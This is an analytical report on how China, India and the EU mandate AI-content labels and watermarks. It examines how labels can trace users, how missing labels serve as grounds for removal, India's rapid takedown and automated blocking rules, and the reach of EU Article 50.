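A watermark can carry a number as a series of bits, each either 0 or 1. A message of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible values. Xinhua reports that 515 million people in China used generative AI in June 2025. Giving each of them a different number would take 29 bits, which have 536,870,912 possible values, because 28 bits have only 268,435,456. Giving each of the 150 billion items in Yu's compliance figures its own number would take 38 bits.

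The number in a hidden label can stand for a user or for a single item. If every picture from Lin's account carries the same user number, anyone with the decoder can see that the pictures came from the same user, and identifying Lin from one of them links Lin to the rest. Random item numbers don't reveal this connection, so an investigator has to consult the provider's log for each picture. Other designs are meant to prove that content came from an AI system without linking it to a user.

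The 29-bit figure assumes that the decoder reads every bit correctly. If it instead misread each bit independently with a probability of 1%, it would read the whole message correctly in only 0.99^29, or about 75%, of pictures. Most of the other readings would point to the wrong person, because 96% of the possible numbers would belong to users. If the decoder produced random bits from an ordinary photograph with no watermark, those bits would also match a real user 96% of the time.

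A longer message reduces this problem because most of its possible values can stay unused. Suppose each of the 515 million users gets a random 64-bit number, and the system accepts a match when up to five bits differ. About 8.3 million values then count as a match for any one user. The chance that random bits match somebody is roughly 515 million × 8.3 million ÷ 2^64, or 1 in 4,300. The next table compares the five-bit limit with a stricter one, on the same assumptions.

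| Bits allowed to differ | Right user's number accepted if 1% of bits are misread | Right user's number accepted if 5% of bits are misread | Random bits wrongly matched to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 99.6% | 60% | About 1 in 820,000 |
| Up to 5 | 99.99% | 90% | About 1 in 4,300 |

The more generous limit copes better with damaged pictures but produces more false matches. In a check of a million pictures without watermarks, it would match about 230 to users who had nothing to do with them. That would be serious if the police treated each match as proof. These calculations assume an idealised system. In practice, errors may cluster, and decoders may not produce random bits from an unmarked picture.

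Deliberate attacks are harder to allow for. OCPL notes that regenerating a picture with another AI model, or compressing it heavily, can damage or destroy the watermark while leaving the picture looking much the same. Watermarking text is harder still. OpenAI's detector missed many marked passages even though it only had to decide whether a watermark was present. A number that distinguishes hundreds of millions of users contains much more information than a yes-or-no answer, so it would need longer passages or a stronger signal.

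### Printer tracking dots

Colour laser printers are an older example of machines that add hidden identifying marks. Many of them print a faint pattern of yellow dots on every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, decoded the dots from one Xerox model and found that they contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

The dots became widely known in 2017, when the Intercept, a news site, published a secret US intelligence report on Russian hacking. The FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency. Outside researchers found the dots in the published scan and read a printer's serial number and a time from them. Many people concluded that the dots had led the FBI to Winner.

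The FBI's affidavit describes a different way of identifying Winner. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of a secure building. An internal audit showed that six people had printed it, and that Winner had been in email contact with the news site from a work computer. Investigators may also have examined the dots, but the affidavit doesn't mention them. The case therefore shows that a published document can contain a usable tracking mark, but not that the mark identified the source.

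Printer dots also depend on records kept elsewhere. The serial number identifies a machine, but an investigator still has to find out who owned it and who was using it at the time. Someone who bought a printer with cash may have left no record. China's content number can lead more directly to a person, because it refers to one item from one company, and that company should have verified the user's identity.

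### Evidence of actual tracing

The most specific public claim that China's labels have helped investigators comes from Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xinhua reported the university's claim that labels made tracing faster in a fake-news case. The claim does not identify the case, and it compares an average with a single investigation, which might have been unusually easy.

Xinhua attributes the improvement to regulators' ability to identify the tool that generated the content and the "nodes" through which it spread. A file's hidden label records the tool but only the last platform, so one file cannot show every node. Investigators could reconstruct more of the route, but they would need to collect copies from several platforms or ask the platforms for their logs.

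Yu's other examples of how the labels help include copyright disputes, forged evidence in court and shoppers who use fake pictures to get refunds. Some of these uses do not require tracing. A shop that receives an AI-made picture of a broken cup already knows which customer sent it, and needs only the part of the label that marks the picture as AI-generated.

None of these examples shows a label leading police to a dissident. Stronger evidence would be a police notice or court judgment stating that officers took a content number from a political post and used it to get the maker's account from the provider.

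## How a missing label becomes grounds for removal and punishment

In China, someone can lose a post or an account over a missing label even if the post is true and harms nobody. This gives officials a simpler ground for removing speech than a rumour charge, although in most of the cases they published in 2026 they also accused the poster of deceiving people.

### What officials no longer have to show

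Suppose Lin, the Chengdu resident in the earlier example, posts on Weibo the picture mocking a local official. Anyone who wants it removed as fake news has to find a false claim in it, and a caricature may not contain one. Removing it for lack of a label requires only that AI made the picture and that Lin did not declare this, whatever the picture means.

A missing label is also a convenient ground for platforms, which handle far more posts than their staff can read. Software can look for a label more easily than it can judge whether a joke is defamatory, and a platform can penalise the poster under its own user agreement. The CAC's notice of 2 September 2026 uses the phrase "依法依约" ("under the law and under the agreement") for such penalties, so readers cannot tell whether an account holder broke a law or only the platform's terms.

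This enforcement is harsher than the labelling rules themselves, which do not order anyone to delete a post for lacking a label.

Chinese officials have other broad grounds for removing content. In the same September notice, the CAC listed accounts that had used AI to rework the classic novels *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*. It objected that the accounts had overturned the characters' established images and invented low-quality plots to attract traffic. Few viewers would mistake such videos for fact, and the CAC did not mention missing labels. Because the CAC can openly penalise parodies of old novels, it seldom needs a technical pretext. A missing label is most useful to it when a post breaks no other rule, or when officials would rather not state their real objection.

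### The regulator and the police

The CAC deals mainly with companies and the police mainly with individuals, and each runs its own campaigns. The CAC's are called Qinglang ("clean and bright") and the police's Jingwang ("cleaning the web"), according to OCPL. In their announcements, the CAC counts items, accounts and apps, while the police describe individuals, usually identified by surname, and the punishment each received.

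OCPL also cites police ministry research that found some ambiguity where the two bodies' powers overlap. A user who posts one unlabelled hoax can therefore face account closure, a police penalty or both.

The CAC works largely by pressuring platforms. During the campaign described in the September notice, its Beijing office had platforms upgrade their content review, and its Guangdong office told individual apps what to correct. Companies that refused to correct problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. Platforms therefore have good reason to remove doubtful posts, because they could be penalized for leaving one up and lose little by removing it.

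Douyin, Weibo and other platforms also expanded their libraries of faces, voices and banned material. Software that uses these libraries to detect fakes of celebrities could use them to find satire of anyone else whose face is included, though the CAC mentions no such use.

Some enforcement goes further than the state requires. Between January and April 2026, Rednote dealt with more than one million cases of AI-related misconduct, including over 800,000 involving accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 involving AI-generated fake posts. OCPL attributes this effort to the company's business interests, because automated accounts undermine the human contact that attracts its users. So a removal on Rednote is not always evidence of what the government wants.

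### What the campaign totals count

The February action dealt most directly with AI labels. On 12 February 2026, the CAC announced that it had acted against accounts publishing false AI-generated content without a label. The campaign led to penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

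The CAC published five groups of examples, which the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree summarised in its monthly AI digest:

- invented animal stories, including a dog that saved a baby at a railway station
- fake videos of athletes, actors and business leaders
- fake pictures and videos of fires
- violent or vulgar versions of children's cartoons
- guides and software for removing AI labels

Most of these cases involve a recognisable harm apart from the missing label. A fake fire can cause panic, and a cloned actor can be used to sell bad products. The dog story is the closest to a pure labelling offence, because it is hard to see who was harmed, but the CAC also complained that the accounts had used invented stories to gain traffic.

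A larger campaign against the misuse of AI began in April. The Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 reported the results of the first phase in *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置*. The targets included missing labels, unregistered AI models, weak safety filters and data poisoning (planting misleading material in the data that AI systems use). The results of the second phase came in September. In November, CCTV News reported the results of another action, against AI impersonation of public figures.

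| Results announced in 2026 | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | False AI content without labels | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | None given |
| 6 July | AI misuse, first phase | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 AI products penalised |
| 10 July | Short videos with missing or wrong labels | Over 241,000 | Over 21,000 | Over 1.275 million labels added or corrected |
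| 2 September | AI misuse, second phase | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 websites and apps penalised |
| 6 November | AI impersonation of public figures | Over 47,000 | 3,961 | None given |

The two largest totals are weak evidence about labels. The second phase covered false information, violence, impersonation, harm to children and fake accounts run by AI. The CAC gave seven groups of example cases, ranging from invented disaster scenes to chatbots with pornographic profiles, and did not cite a missing label as the offence in any of them. It mentioned labels only when describing how AI companies had improved their compliance.

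The CAC did not break its totals down by subject, so a figure of 5.61 million could include a great deal of political speech or almost none. Adding up the rows could also count the same material more than once, because one fake video of a celebrity might fall under several campaigns.

### The six-option rule for short videos

In May 2026, the CAC extended compulsory labelling to short videos in general, including those made without AI. Anyone who uploads one must now choose a category before publishing it. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) lists the options:

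- fictional or dramatised content
- AI-generated content
- marketing information
- reposted content
- personal opinion
- no label required

The last option is for recordings of real life, and viewers do not see it. The other five produce a notice on the video.

The CAC had announced the initiative on 21 March. It argued that unlabelled fiction, staged marketing and AI content were misleading the public and disrupting social order, according to Yang's *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (2026). Twelve platforms tried out the labels first. Six of them, including Douyin and Rednote, removed more than 37,000 videos in about a month, suspended over 3,400 accounts and added labels to more than 600,000 videos, according to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026).

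When CCTV News tested all twelve platforms in early June, only JD.com and Baidu's publishing service still let users post without choosing. CCTV said the rule was meant to make every item's source traceable and its poster accountable. Platforms must also review older videos in batches, correct their labels and warn the people who posted them.

The earlier duty to label AI content concerns how someone made a video. The six options also cover what kind of statement the video makes, which is harder to settle. An AI-generated cartoon about a mayor can also be fictional and express an opinion, but the rule requires the poster to choose one label. Somebody could then argue that a different label was correct.

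The choice is riskier for someone posting a real grievance. A worker who films unsafe conditions in a factory can choose "no label required", which amounts to claiming that the video records real events. If the factory or a local official denies the story, the worker may be accused of false labelling as well as spreading a rumour. Choosing "personal opinion" may be safer, but it presents evidence as a point of view, and choosing "fictional" would mean saying that the events were invented.

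This danger follows from the rule's design, but none of the cases the CAC published in July involves such a worker. CCTV quoted Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as supporting graded penalties for accounts that deliberately choose false labels or publish rumours.

### The July results

The CAC reported the first results on 10 July in a notice about badly labelled short videos. In nearly two months, the main platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos, penalised over 21,000 accounts, and added or corrected labels more than 1.275 million times. Local CAC offices summoned some smaller platforms that had not properly enforced the rule.

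Platforms fixed about five labels for every video they removed, which suggests that correction was the normal response. In the trial, however, the six platforms added about 16 labels for every removal. Enforcement may have become harsher once the rule was compulsory everywhere, though the two sets of figures cover different groups of platforms.

The removals are also a tiny fraction of what people post. OCPL estimates that people upload more than 130 million videos a day across the Chinese internet. At that rate, the platforms removed roughly one video for every 30,000 uploaded during the period. Since many unlabelled videos stay online, platforms and officials have a wide choice of whom to penalise. OCPL considers the recurring campaigns a deterrent because they remind people that the regulator is watching, even though it tolerates much non-compliance.

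### Staged hardship and social anxiety

The CAC published four groups of cases with the July results. All of them involved staged or invented stories without a label, and the CAC did not describe any as AI-generated.

Accounts in the first group acted out stories about a pregnant disabled woman and a seriously ill child whose family needed donations. The CAC accused them of exploiting public sympathy and closed them. Accounts in the second group showed fictional delivery riders in distress, including a single father who took his child along on deliveries and a rider who scratched a luxury car. The CAC accused these accounts of playing up misery and misleading the public.

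The third group consisted of family dramas about quarrels between wives and mothers-in-law, a love triangle, and a couple who had been together for five years but could not agree on a bride price, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. The CAC accused the accounts of deliberately exaggerating family conflicts and intensifying "social anxiety". The fourth group contained invented good deeds, such as a Bentley driver rescuing newlyweds stranded on a motorway. The CAC complained that this "false positive energy" had won the public's goodwill by deception.

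There is a strong case for reading all this as consumer protection. Viewers may give money to a sick child who does not exist, or trust or buy from someone whose good deeds are invented. The fourth group supports this reading most clearly, because a censor who only wanted cheerful content would have left the generous Bentley driver alone. The rule itself also does not ban sad stories, since a drama can stay online if its maker labels it as fiction.

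But the CAC's reasons go beyond deception. A viewer who mistakes a fictional quarrel about a bride price for a real one loses little by it. If the harm is that the quarrel intensifies social anxiety, footage of a real quarrel or a labelled drama could do the same. The CAC is objecting to the subject's effect on the public, which a label does not remove.

Marriage is also a sensitive subject for the government, which wants more births. AFP's *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content during Lunar New Year* (2026) reports that the CAC announced a holiday crackdown on the same day as its February announcement about AI labels. The crackdown covered, among other things, content that stirred up fear of marriage or having children. The CAC was therefore openly restricting pessimism about marriage, without relying on labels, a few months before the bride-price videos came down, though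 this does not prove that they were removed for the same reason.

Some commentary on the rule also suggests this. In the CCTV report, Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, urged platforms to recommend vulgar, staged and divisive videos less and to promote "positive energy" more. A China Daily vocabulary column printed the rule beside a 2016 speech in which Xi Jinping called for the same thing. Because these come from an academic and an editor, they are weaker evidence than the CAC's own wording.

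Consumer protection explains most of the July cases better than political control does. The bride-price dramas are the clearest exception, and the delivery-rider case may be another, because low pay and hard work are real public issues. In both cases, the CAC could use the missing label to penalise videos on a subject it disliked without showing that labelled or truthful videos about it were unlawful.

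### Rumour cases

Police cases usually have a different legal basis. In June 2026, police in Shehong, a county in Sichuan, announced that they had punished a woman surnamed Dong over a story about a drunken man attacking people with a knife. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Dong had joined online groups that shared ways to earn money from AI-written articles. She asked the chatbot Doubao for a recent, true and verifiable news story with a sensational headline, and it made one up. She had earned 15 yuan, about $2.20, from nearly a year of such posts.

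The police gave Dong an administrative penalty for spreading false information and disrupting public order, and ordered the posts deleted. They did not cite a missing label. Dong apparently believed the story. An "AI-generated" notice would have been more honest, but the story would still have been false.

In the Shehong case, police found the post during routine online patrols, and nothing suggests that they needed a hidden label to trace it to Dong. They then published a screenshot of the private prompts Dong had typed into Doubao. Jiang does not explain whether they got the prompts from Dong's phone or from ByteDance, which owns both Doubao and Toutiao, the platform where the story appeared.

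Many of the other cases concern invented accidents and disasters. In Datong, an employee surnamed Zhao used AI to make a video about a workshop explosion that had supposedly left a worker badly burned. Investigators found that no such accident had happened at the company, and police gave Zhao an administrative penalty. Other cases from the same province involved a fake fire at a concert venue and a road accident that supposedly killed three people. OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026) reports that police in Gansu and Henan issued warnings and penalties in March over fake war reports and disaster news. OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* reports that after floods in several provinces, the authorities detained four people and penalised 23 others for AI-made disaster content.

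Criminal punishment requires more than a missing label. Jiang reports that it can apply to people who invent false information about emergencies, epidemics, disasters or police incidents, or who knowingly spread it, if this seriously disrupts public order. Some cases involve other subjects. 证券时报 reports that police placed a person surnamed Luo in criminal detention over an AI-assisted rumour that the founder of the drinks company Eastroc did not drink its products.

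| Question | Labelling offence | Rumour offence |
|---|---|---|
| What must the authority establish? | The content needed a label and lacked one | The claim was false; for a crime, it also seriously disrupted public order |
| Who usually acts? | The CAC and platforms | The police |
| What usually happens in the published cases? | Removal, a corrected label, or a muted or closed account | A warning, deletion or administrative penalty, and sometimes detention |
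| Would a label have prevented it? | Usually | Not necessarily |

Rumour offences are more dangerous for the individual because they can lead to detention. They also give the accused more to contest, at least in principle. Zhao could have tried to prove that the explosion happened, but proving that content is true is no defence against an accusation of leaving off a label.

The first defence may be weak in practice. When a rumour concerns an accident or a police matter, the authorities who bring the case often control the evidence about what happened.

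### A court treats the missing label as a fault

In March 2026, a Beijing court combined the two kinds of fault in a civil case that China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) calls a landmark. A user had made AI-generated videos about a livestreaming host who had died, alleging that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been under pressure to stream 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its reputation.

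The court held that people who use AI must check whether its output is true before publishing it. It also found that the user had broken the rules by failing to label the videos and cite sources, and ordered an apology and compensation. Wu Jiao, the presiding judge, said that using AI does not excuse anyone from responsibility for what they publish.

The missing label counted against the user, but the court had also found the allegations false, so the ruling does not establish that someone would owe compensation for an accurate video without a label. However, a company facing criticism, such as an agency accused of overwork, can now cite a missing label as well as any factual error.

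### The search for political cases

The CAC published 20 groups of examples in its February, July, September and November notices. None mentions criticism of the Communist Party, a national leader or a government decision.

In the closest case, from June 2026, Chinese authorities acted against accounts that had used AI to make false or defamatory stories about the military, according to OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026). OECD's summary does not mention missing labels. The stated harms included damage to soldiers' reputation and to military morale. Satire and accurate criticism can cause the same harms as a hoax about a battle, so the reasoning could extend to them.

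Other rumours involved public policy without criticising it. In a review of rumours from May 2026, China's official rumour-rebuttal platform listed false claims about Beijing car registrations, motor insurance and driving tests under the heading "distorting policies on people's livelihood and creating public anxiety", which sounds like a category for dissent. An earlier official list came closer to criticism of the state. According to Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines*, it included a false story that a fruit seller in Shandong had been fined 1.4 million yuan for lacking a business licence. The story made local officials look cruel, and many readers evidently found it believable.

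The lack of political examples is limited reassurance, because officials choose which cases to publish and have little reason to advertise the removal of criticism. The July notice named only 18 of more than 21,000 accounts, and the September notice only 23 of more than 49,000. In September and November, the CAC replaced part of each account's name with asterisks, so outsiders cannot easily look up what the accounts had posted.

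## India's labelling rules and rapid takedown orders

On 10 February 2026, India's IT ministry, MeitY, issued a legal notification that introduced AI labels and cut the time platforms have to obey takedown orders from 36 hours to three. It took effect ten days later. In China, a missing label can itself be the reason for removing a post. India's takedown powers do not depend on the label, so a satirist who labels a video correctly can still have it removed.

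### Which content needs a label

The notification amends the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which set out what online companies must do to keep safe harbour, their legal protection from liability for what users post. It adds the term "synthetically generated information" (SGI). Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a guide on a government portal, describes SGI as audio or visual content that someone has created or altered by computer so that it appears real. The content must also show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing.

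India requires a label on a realistic fake video of a minister, but not on a drawn caricature of the same minister or a chatbot's written answer. China's rules also cover text and clearly unrealistic pictures.

The amendment excludes routine editing, formatting, transcription, translation, accessibility improvements, teaching materials and research, according to Bar and Bench (2026), an Indian legal news site. These exclusions apply only if the result is not a false or misleading electronic record. The list does not include satire. Probir Roy Chowdhury, a partner at the law firm JSA, says platforms find it hard to tell satire from malicious disinformation at scale because the difference often depends on context and intent.

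### Labels, identifiers and declarations

A company whose service lets people create or spread SGI must label it prominently. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or a similar record, including a unique identifier for the "computer resource" that made or changed the file. It must not let anyone remove or alter the label or metadata. It is uncertain how far these duties reach beyond platforms. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes it as unclear whether they cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

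Before a post appears, large social media platforms must also ask the user whether it is SGI, check the answer with automated tools or other technical means, and add a notice if the content proves to be synthetic. India therefore clearly requires platforms to look for synthetic content, while China may not require this. Unlike China, India has no "possible" or "suspected" notices for doubtful cases.

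India's identifier is also less clearly defined than China's content number. NDTV, a broadcaster, compares it to "digital DNA" that makes every AI creation traceable. WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video and technology, interprets the rule more narrowly in its critique *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026). It says the identifier points to a company's system and contains nothing about how someone made the content. If so, a company might be able to comply with one code for its tool, which would reveal much less about a user than a separate number for each file.

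But the rules do not require data minimisation or prevent a company from using an identifier it can link to an account. WITNESS warns that the government could compel companies to make that link, which would allow the kind of tracing described earlier for China. The rules also do not require a digital signature or any other way to check whether someone has altered the metadata.

### How the duties connect to control

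A platform that knowingly allows SGI in breach of the rules, or fails to act on it, risks losing safe harbour, its protection from liability for what its users post. The amendment states that removing content in compliance with the rules does not put safe harbour at risk. As in China, platforms therefore have good reason to remove doubtful posts.

The filtering duty applies before anyone has complained. Companies that enable SGI must use automated measures to block any SGI that violates "any law for the time being in force". Software can recognise copies of known child abuse images fairly well, but deciding whether a new video defames a politician is much harder.

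A platform must remove published content within three hours of receiving a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. This applies to every kind of content, as Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas points out, so the government does not have to show that AI was involved. Many notices arrive through Sahyog, an online portal the government launched in 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reportedly connected its systems directly to the portal so that it can process orders without review by an employee (Iyer, 2026, *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*).

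A complaint can also lead to a takedown without any official's involvement. Platforms have two hours, down from 24, to act on complaints about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or "morphed" content. The short limit makes sense for intimate images, but Vikaspedia lists impersonation and morphed content separately from nudity. A realistic spoof of a politician could count as impersonation or morphed content.

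Companies must also warn users every three months that the consequences of violating the SGI rules can include disclosure of their identity. WITNESS objects that the platform may give the user's name to a private complainant who claims to be a victim or to act for one. Vikaspedia describes the provision more cautiously, as disclosure to a complainant or an authority where the law requires it and with due process. If that is right, the clause may add little to existing law. It still doesn't require the platform to warn the user before disclosure, and it sets no standard of proof for the complainant's claim.

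### A satirical video under the rules

In a hypothetical case, Meera, who lives in Pune, uses AI to make a 20-second video of a state minister cutting the ribbon on a new bridge, which then collapses. The minister looks and sounds real, so the video is SGI, and Meera declares this when she uploads it to Instagram. The right-hand column of the table largely follows WITNESS's account of what the rules leave out.

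| Stage | What happens to the video | Meera's notice and right of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | A filter checks whether it violates any Indian law | Neither, if the filter blocks it |
| Upload | The platform checks her declaration and adds a label | She can see the label, but has no set procedure for correcting a mistaken check |
| Complaint from the minister's office | The platform may have two hours to remove it as impersonation | Neither is guaranteed |
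| Order from an official | The platform has three hours to remove it | Neither is guaranteed |
| Reposts by other people | Software blocks identical copies | Neither is guaranteed to Meera or the people who reposted it |
| Request for her identity | The platform may disclose it where the law allows | No notice beforehand and no procedure for contesting the claim |

Meera may be able to use the platform's ordinary complaints procedure once she discovers the removal. The platform then has seven days to answer, and by then a joke about that week's news may be out of date. She could also go to court, but this is expensive, and she may not know who ordered the removal or which law they cited.

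Her honest label doesn't protect her at any of these stages. It would help her show that she didn't mean to deceive anyone, but an official who considers the video defamatory can order its removal anyway. Leaving the label off would have given the platform another reason to remove it.

### The government's case and the consultation

The government says the rules address deepfakes, misinformation and other unlawful content that misleads people, violates their privacy or threatens "national integrity". "National integrity" is as open to interpretation as the "social stability" that Chinese officials cite, but the other harms are real. A scammer with a cloned voice can cheat many people in 36 hours, the time platforms previously had to obey a takedown order.

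Officials also defend how they use their powers. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that, according to the government's Press Information Bureau, most takedowns in the past two years targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. They contrast this with an analysis by SFLC.in, a digital rights group in Delhi, which found that most of the content removed after this year's youth protests was political. Both claims could be true, because they cover different periods.

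MeitY eased the labelling duties after consulting the public on a draft in October 2025. The draft had required a label covering at least 10% of a picture, or the first 10% of a recording, according to Khaitan & Co's *Proposed amendments to the IT Intermediary Rules*. The final rules require only that the label be prominent. MeitY also limited the rules to audio and visual content and excluded routine uses of AI. WITNESS, which had asked for changes of this kind, called them genuine improvements.

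But the final text also contained major provisions that the public had not seen in the draft, including the three-hour deadline, the filtering duty and the disclosure of a user's identity. People could object to the size of a label but not to the measures that most affect what they may say. China's Deep Synthesis Provisions changed in a similar way between draft and final text.

### The objections

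WITNESS accepts that platforms should act quickly on child abuse material and intimate images, but objects that the same three-hour limit applies to defamation and everything else. It also expects unreliable detection software to flag some genuine footage as synthetic. During a protest or an election, officials could exploit the resulting doubt to have real evidence removed. This is a form of the liar's dividend, the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

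The Internet Freedom Foundation, another Delhi digital rights group, is more concerned about Sahyog. India's older blocking power, section 69A of the Information Technology Act, has safeguards that the Supreme Court relied on when it upheld the section in 2015. A senior official must give written reasons, a committee must review the order, and an identifiable user must have a chance to respond. Sahyog notices rely on a different provision, section 79(3)(b), and the foundation says they lack "hearings, independent committee review, or public disclosure". Human Rights Watch (2026) quotes the foundation's prediction that the portal would become the government's main tool of censorship.

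The government presented its October 2025 change to these notices as an added safeguard, according to Digital India, an official website. Requiring an official to give reasons is an improvement, but it doesn't help users who never see those reasons.

Human Rights Watch argues that each amendment since 2021 has increased official control over online content, and that the government has used the rules against dissent while claiming to fight fake news and hate speech. Its evidence is blocked posts and suspended accounts, which supports the case against the takedown powers much more strongly than the case against labels. The objections to the identifier and the identity clause are about what the rules would permit, and none of the removals described below involved either.

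### The second draft amendment

MeitY proposed further changes in March 2026. *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) set a comment deadline of 14 April, which the ministry later extended to 29 April. Platforms must currently obey court orders and formal government notices to keep their safe harbour. The draft would also require them to follow official advisories, clarifications, guidelines and codes of practice, which a ministry can issue far more easily.

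The draft would also require ordinary people who comment on the news to follow the same "Code of Ethics" as professional publishers. Indian courts have already suspended the requirement for digital news media to comply with this code. A committee of officials could review people's posts and recommend anything from an apology to removal.

It is unclear whether the government has adopted the draft, abandoned it or left it pending. In October 2026, on the day of a large protest in Delhi, MeitY sent Meta an advisory about its recommendation algorithms, asking it to make sure that users were not overexposed to "a single or limited set of narratives". Under the draft, a platform that ignored such an advisory could lose its safe harbour.

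### Automated blocking since February

The February notification also changed Rule 4(4), and this change has had more visible effects than the labelling duties. Large platforms were previously expected to try to use automated tools against unlawful content. They must now use such tools to find and block anything "exactly identical" to content they have already removed under an official order. This applies to photographs, text and real footage as well as synthetic media.

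Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months (Sinha, *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, 2026). The new rule was in force for just over four months of the 2026 period. Only Indonesia had more restrictions, with 20.6 million (Hindustan Times, *Meta's India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million*, 2026).

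Meta attributes the increase to copies its software found, not to more formal orders. Government figures make this plausible. Between March and July, agencies sent about 298,000 web addresses to all platforms, 82% of them from state authorities. That is only about an eighteenth of the number of items that Meta alone restricted, though the periods differ slightly. Each order can now remove many posts, so a mistaken or abusive order does more damage than it used to.

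Meta and the youth wing of the opposition Congress party disagree about whether the software blocks only exact copies. The youth wing says that Meta restricted ordinary posts by its members between 29 September and 23 November. These included a wedding invitation, birthday wishes and tributes to a former prime minister, according to *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court* (Jha, 2026). The party says the posts had only the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, in common, and alleges that Meta uses these as keywords. Meta says that its system, which it is still refining, looks for "100% identical copies". One possible explanation is that the software matches single photographs instead of whole posts. If so, one order against a post containing a common picture of Gandhi could cause the software to block every greeting that reused it.

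### Removals of political satire

Satirists have lost posts and accounts since February, but none of the reported cases turned on a missing AI label.

| What the platform restricted | When | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satirical posts on X, many of them about the government or Prime Minister Narendra Modi | From February 2026 | Government blocking orders under older powers |
| The Cockroach Janata Party's Instagram account | July 2026 | A "legal request", probably under older powers |
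| The cartoonist Satish Acharya's Instagram account | September to October 2026 | Meta's automated system, probably under Rule 4(4) |
| A post on X by the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy | Around the start of December 2026 | A MeitY blocking request under older powers |

The Cockroach Janata Party is a satirical movement that began on Instagram after India's chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. It has 24.8 million followers there, more than any political party in India, and led protests that ended with the education minister's resignation. Instagram temporarily blocked the account in India after a protest on 20 July. The founder blamed Modi, but Instagram's notice mentioned only a legal request.

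Rangaswamy had mocked a regional party's position on a bill to redraw electoral boundaries. X restricted the post within hours and told him that MeitY had requested the restriction. SFLC.in counted 24 blocking orders connected with that bill. His case shows that officials can act very quickly against satire of parties other than Modi's, without mentioning AI.

The older powers also affect factual posts. X sent the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta two police notices seeking the removal of videos, one of a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary and the other of pilgrims blocking a highway. Inspectors signed both notices, and Gupta says senior officers in both districts knew nothing about them (Singh, 2026, *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*). The police claimed the highway video promoted violence.

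The February amendment still affects cases like these because it shortened the deadline for obeying takedown orders and required platforms to look for copies. Officials can now use their older powers faster and against more posts. These changes would have the same effect without the AI labelling requirement. The labelling rules may have led to other removals that nobody has reported, because Meta's notices often omit both the law and the authority behind a restriction. Surya and Usmani requested official information about Sahyog notices but received no answer.

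### The court challenges

The main legal challenges concern blocking powers. The comedian Kunal Kamra has asked the Bombay High Court to review Sahyog and an amendment on content blocking. In July 2026 the court gave the central government until the 29th to reply (Benwal 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*).

LiveLaw, a legal news site, is challenging the automated blocking rule in the Delhi High Court after Instagram restricted two of its videos about Supreme Court proceedings (LiveLaw, 2026). The court issued notice on 19 November, which formally requires the other side to respond. Manu Jain, who runs social media for the Congress party's youth wing, filed a separate petition six days later against Meta and two ministries. Meta opposed it on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027.

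## Labelling mandates in the European Union and other countries

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, places duties on the companies that supply AI tools and on the organisations and professionals who use them. It exempts private individuals and doesn't require anyone to delete unlabelled posts. It also has no equivalent to India's rule that a platform can lose its legal protection if it knowingly leaves realistic AI content unlabelled.

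How easily a government could misuse a labelling law depends largely on who must label, what the hidden mark contains and whether a missing label leads to removal. It also matters who can find out the author's identity and who hears disputes. The EU's rules are much safer for a satirist than China's or India's on most of these points, though they favour the police in two ways.

### Who must label in the EU

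Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. Providers must mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate so that software can identify the output as artificial. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system professionally. Deployers must give the public a visible or audible notice when they publish a deepfake or certain kinds of AI-written text. Separate parts of Article 50 cover chatbots and systems that detect people's emotions.

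The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented politician counts as a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or an AI-generated cartoon of a historical event does not. The visible label is therefore required only for realistic content, as in India, but the provider's hidden mark is also required for the sphinx and the cartoon.

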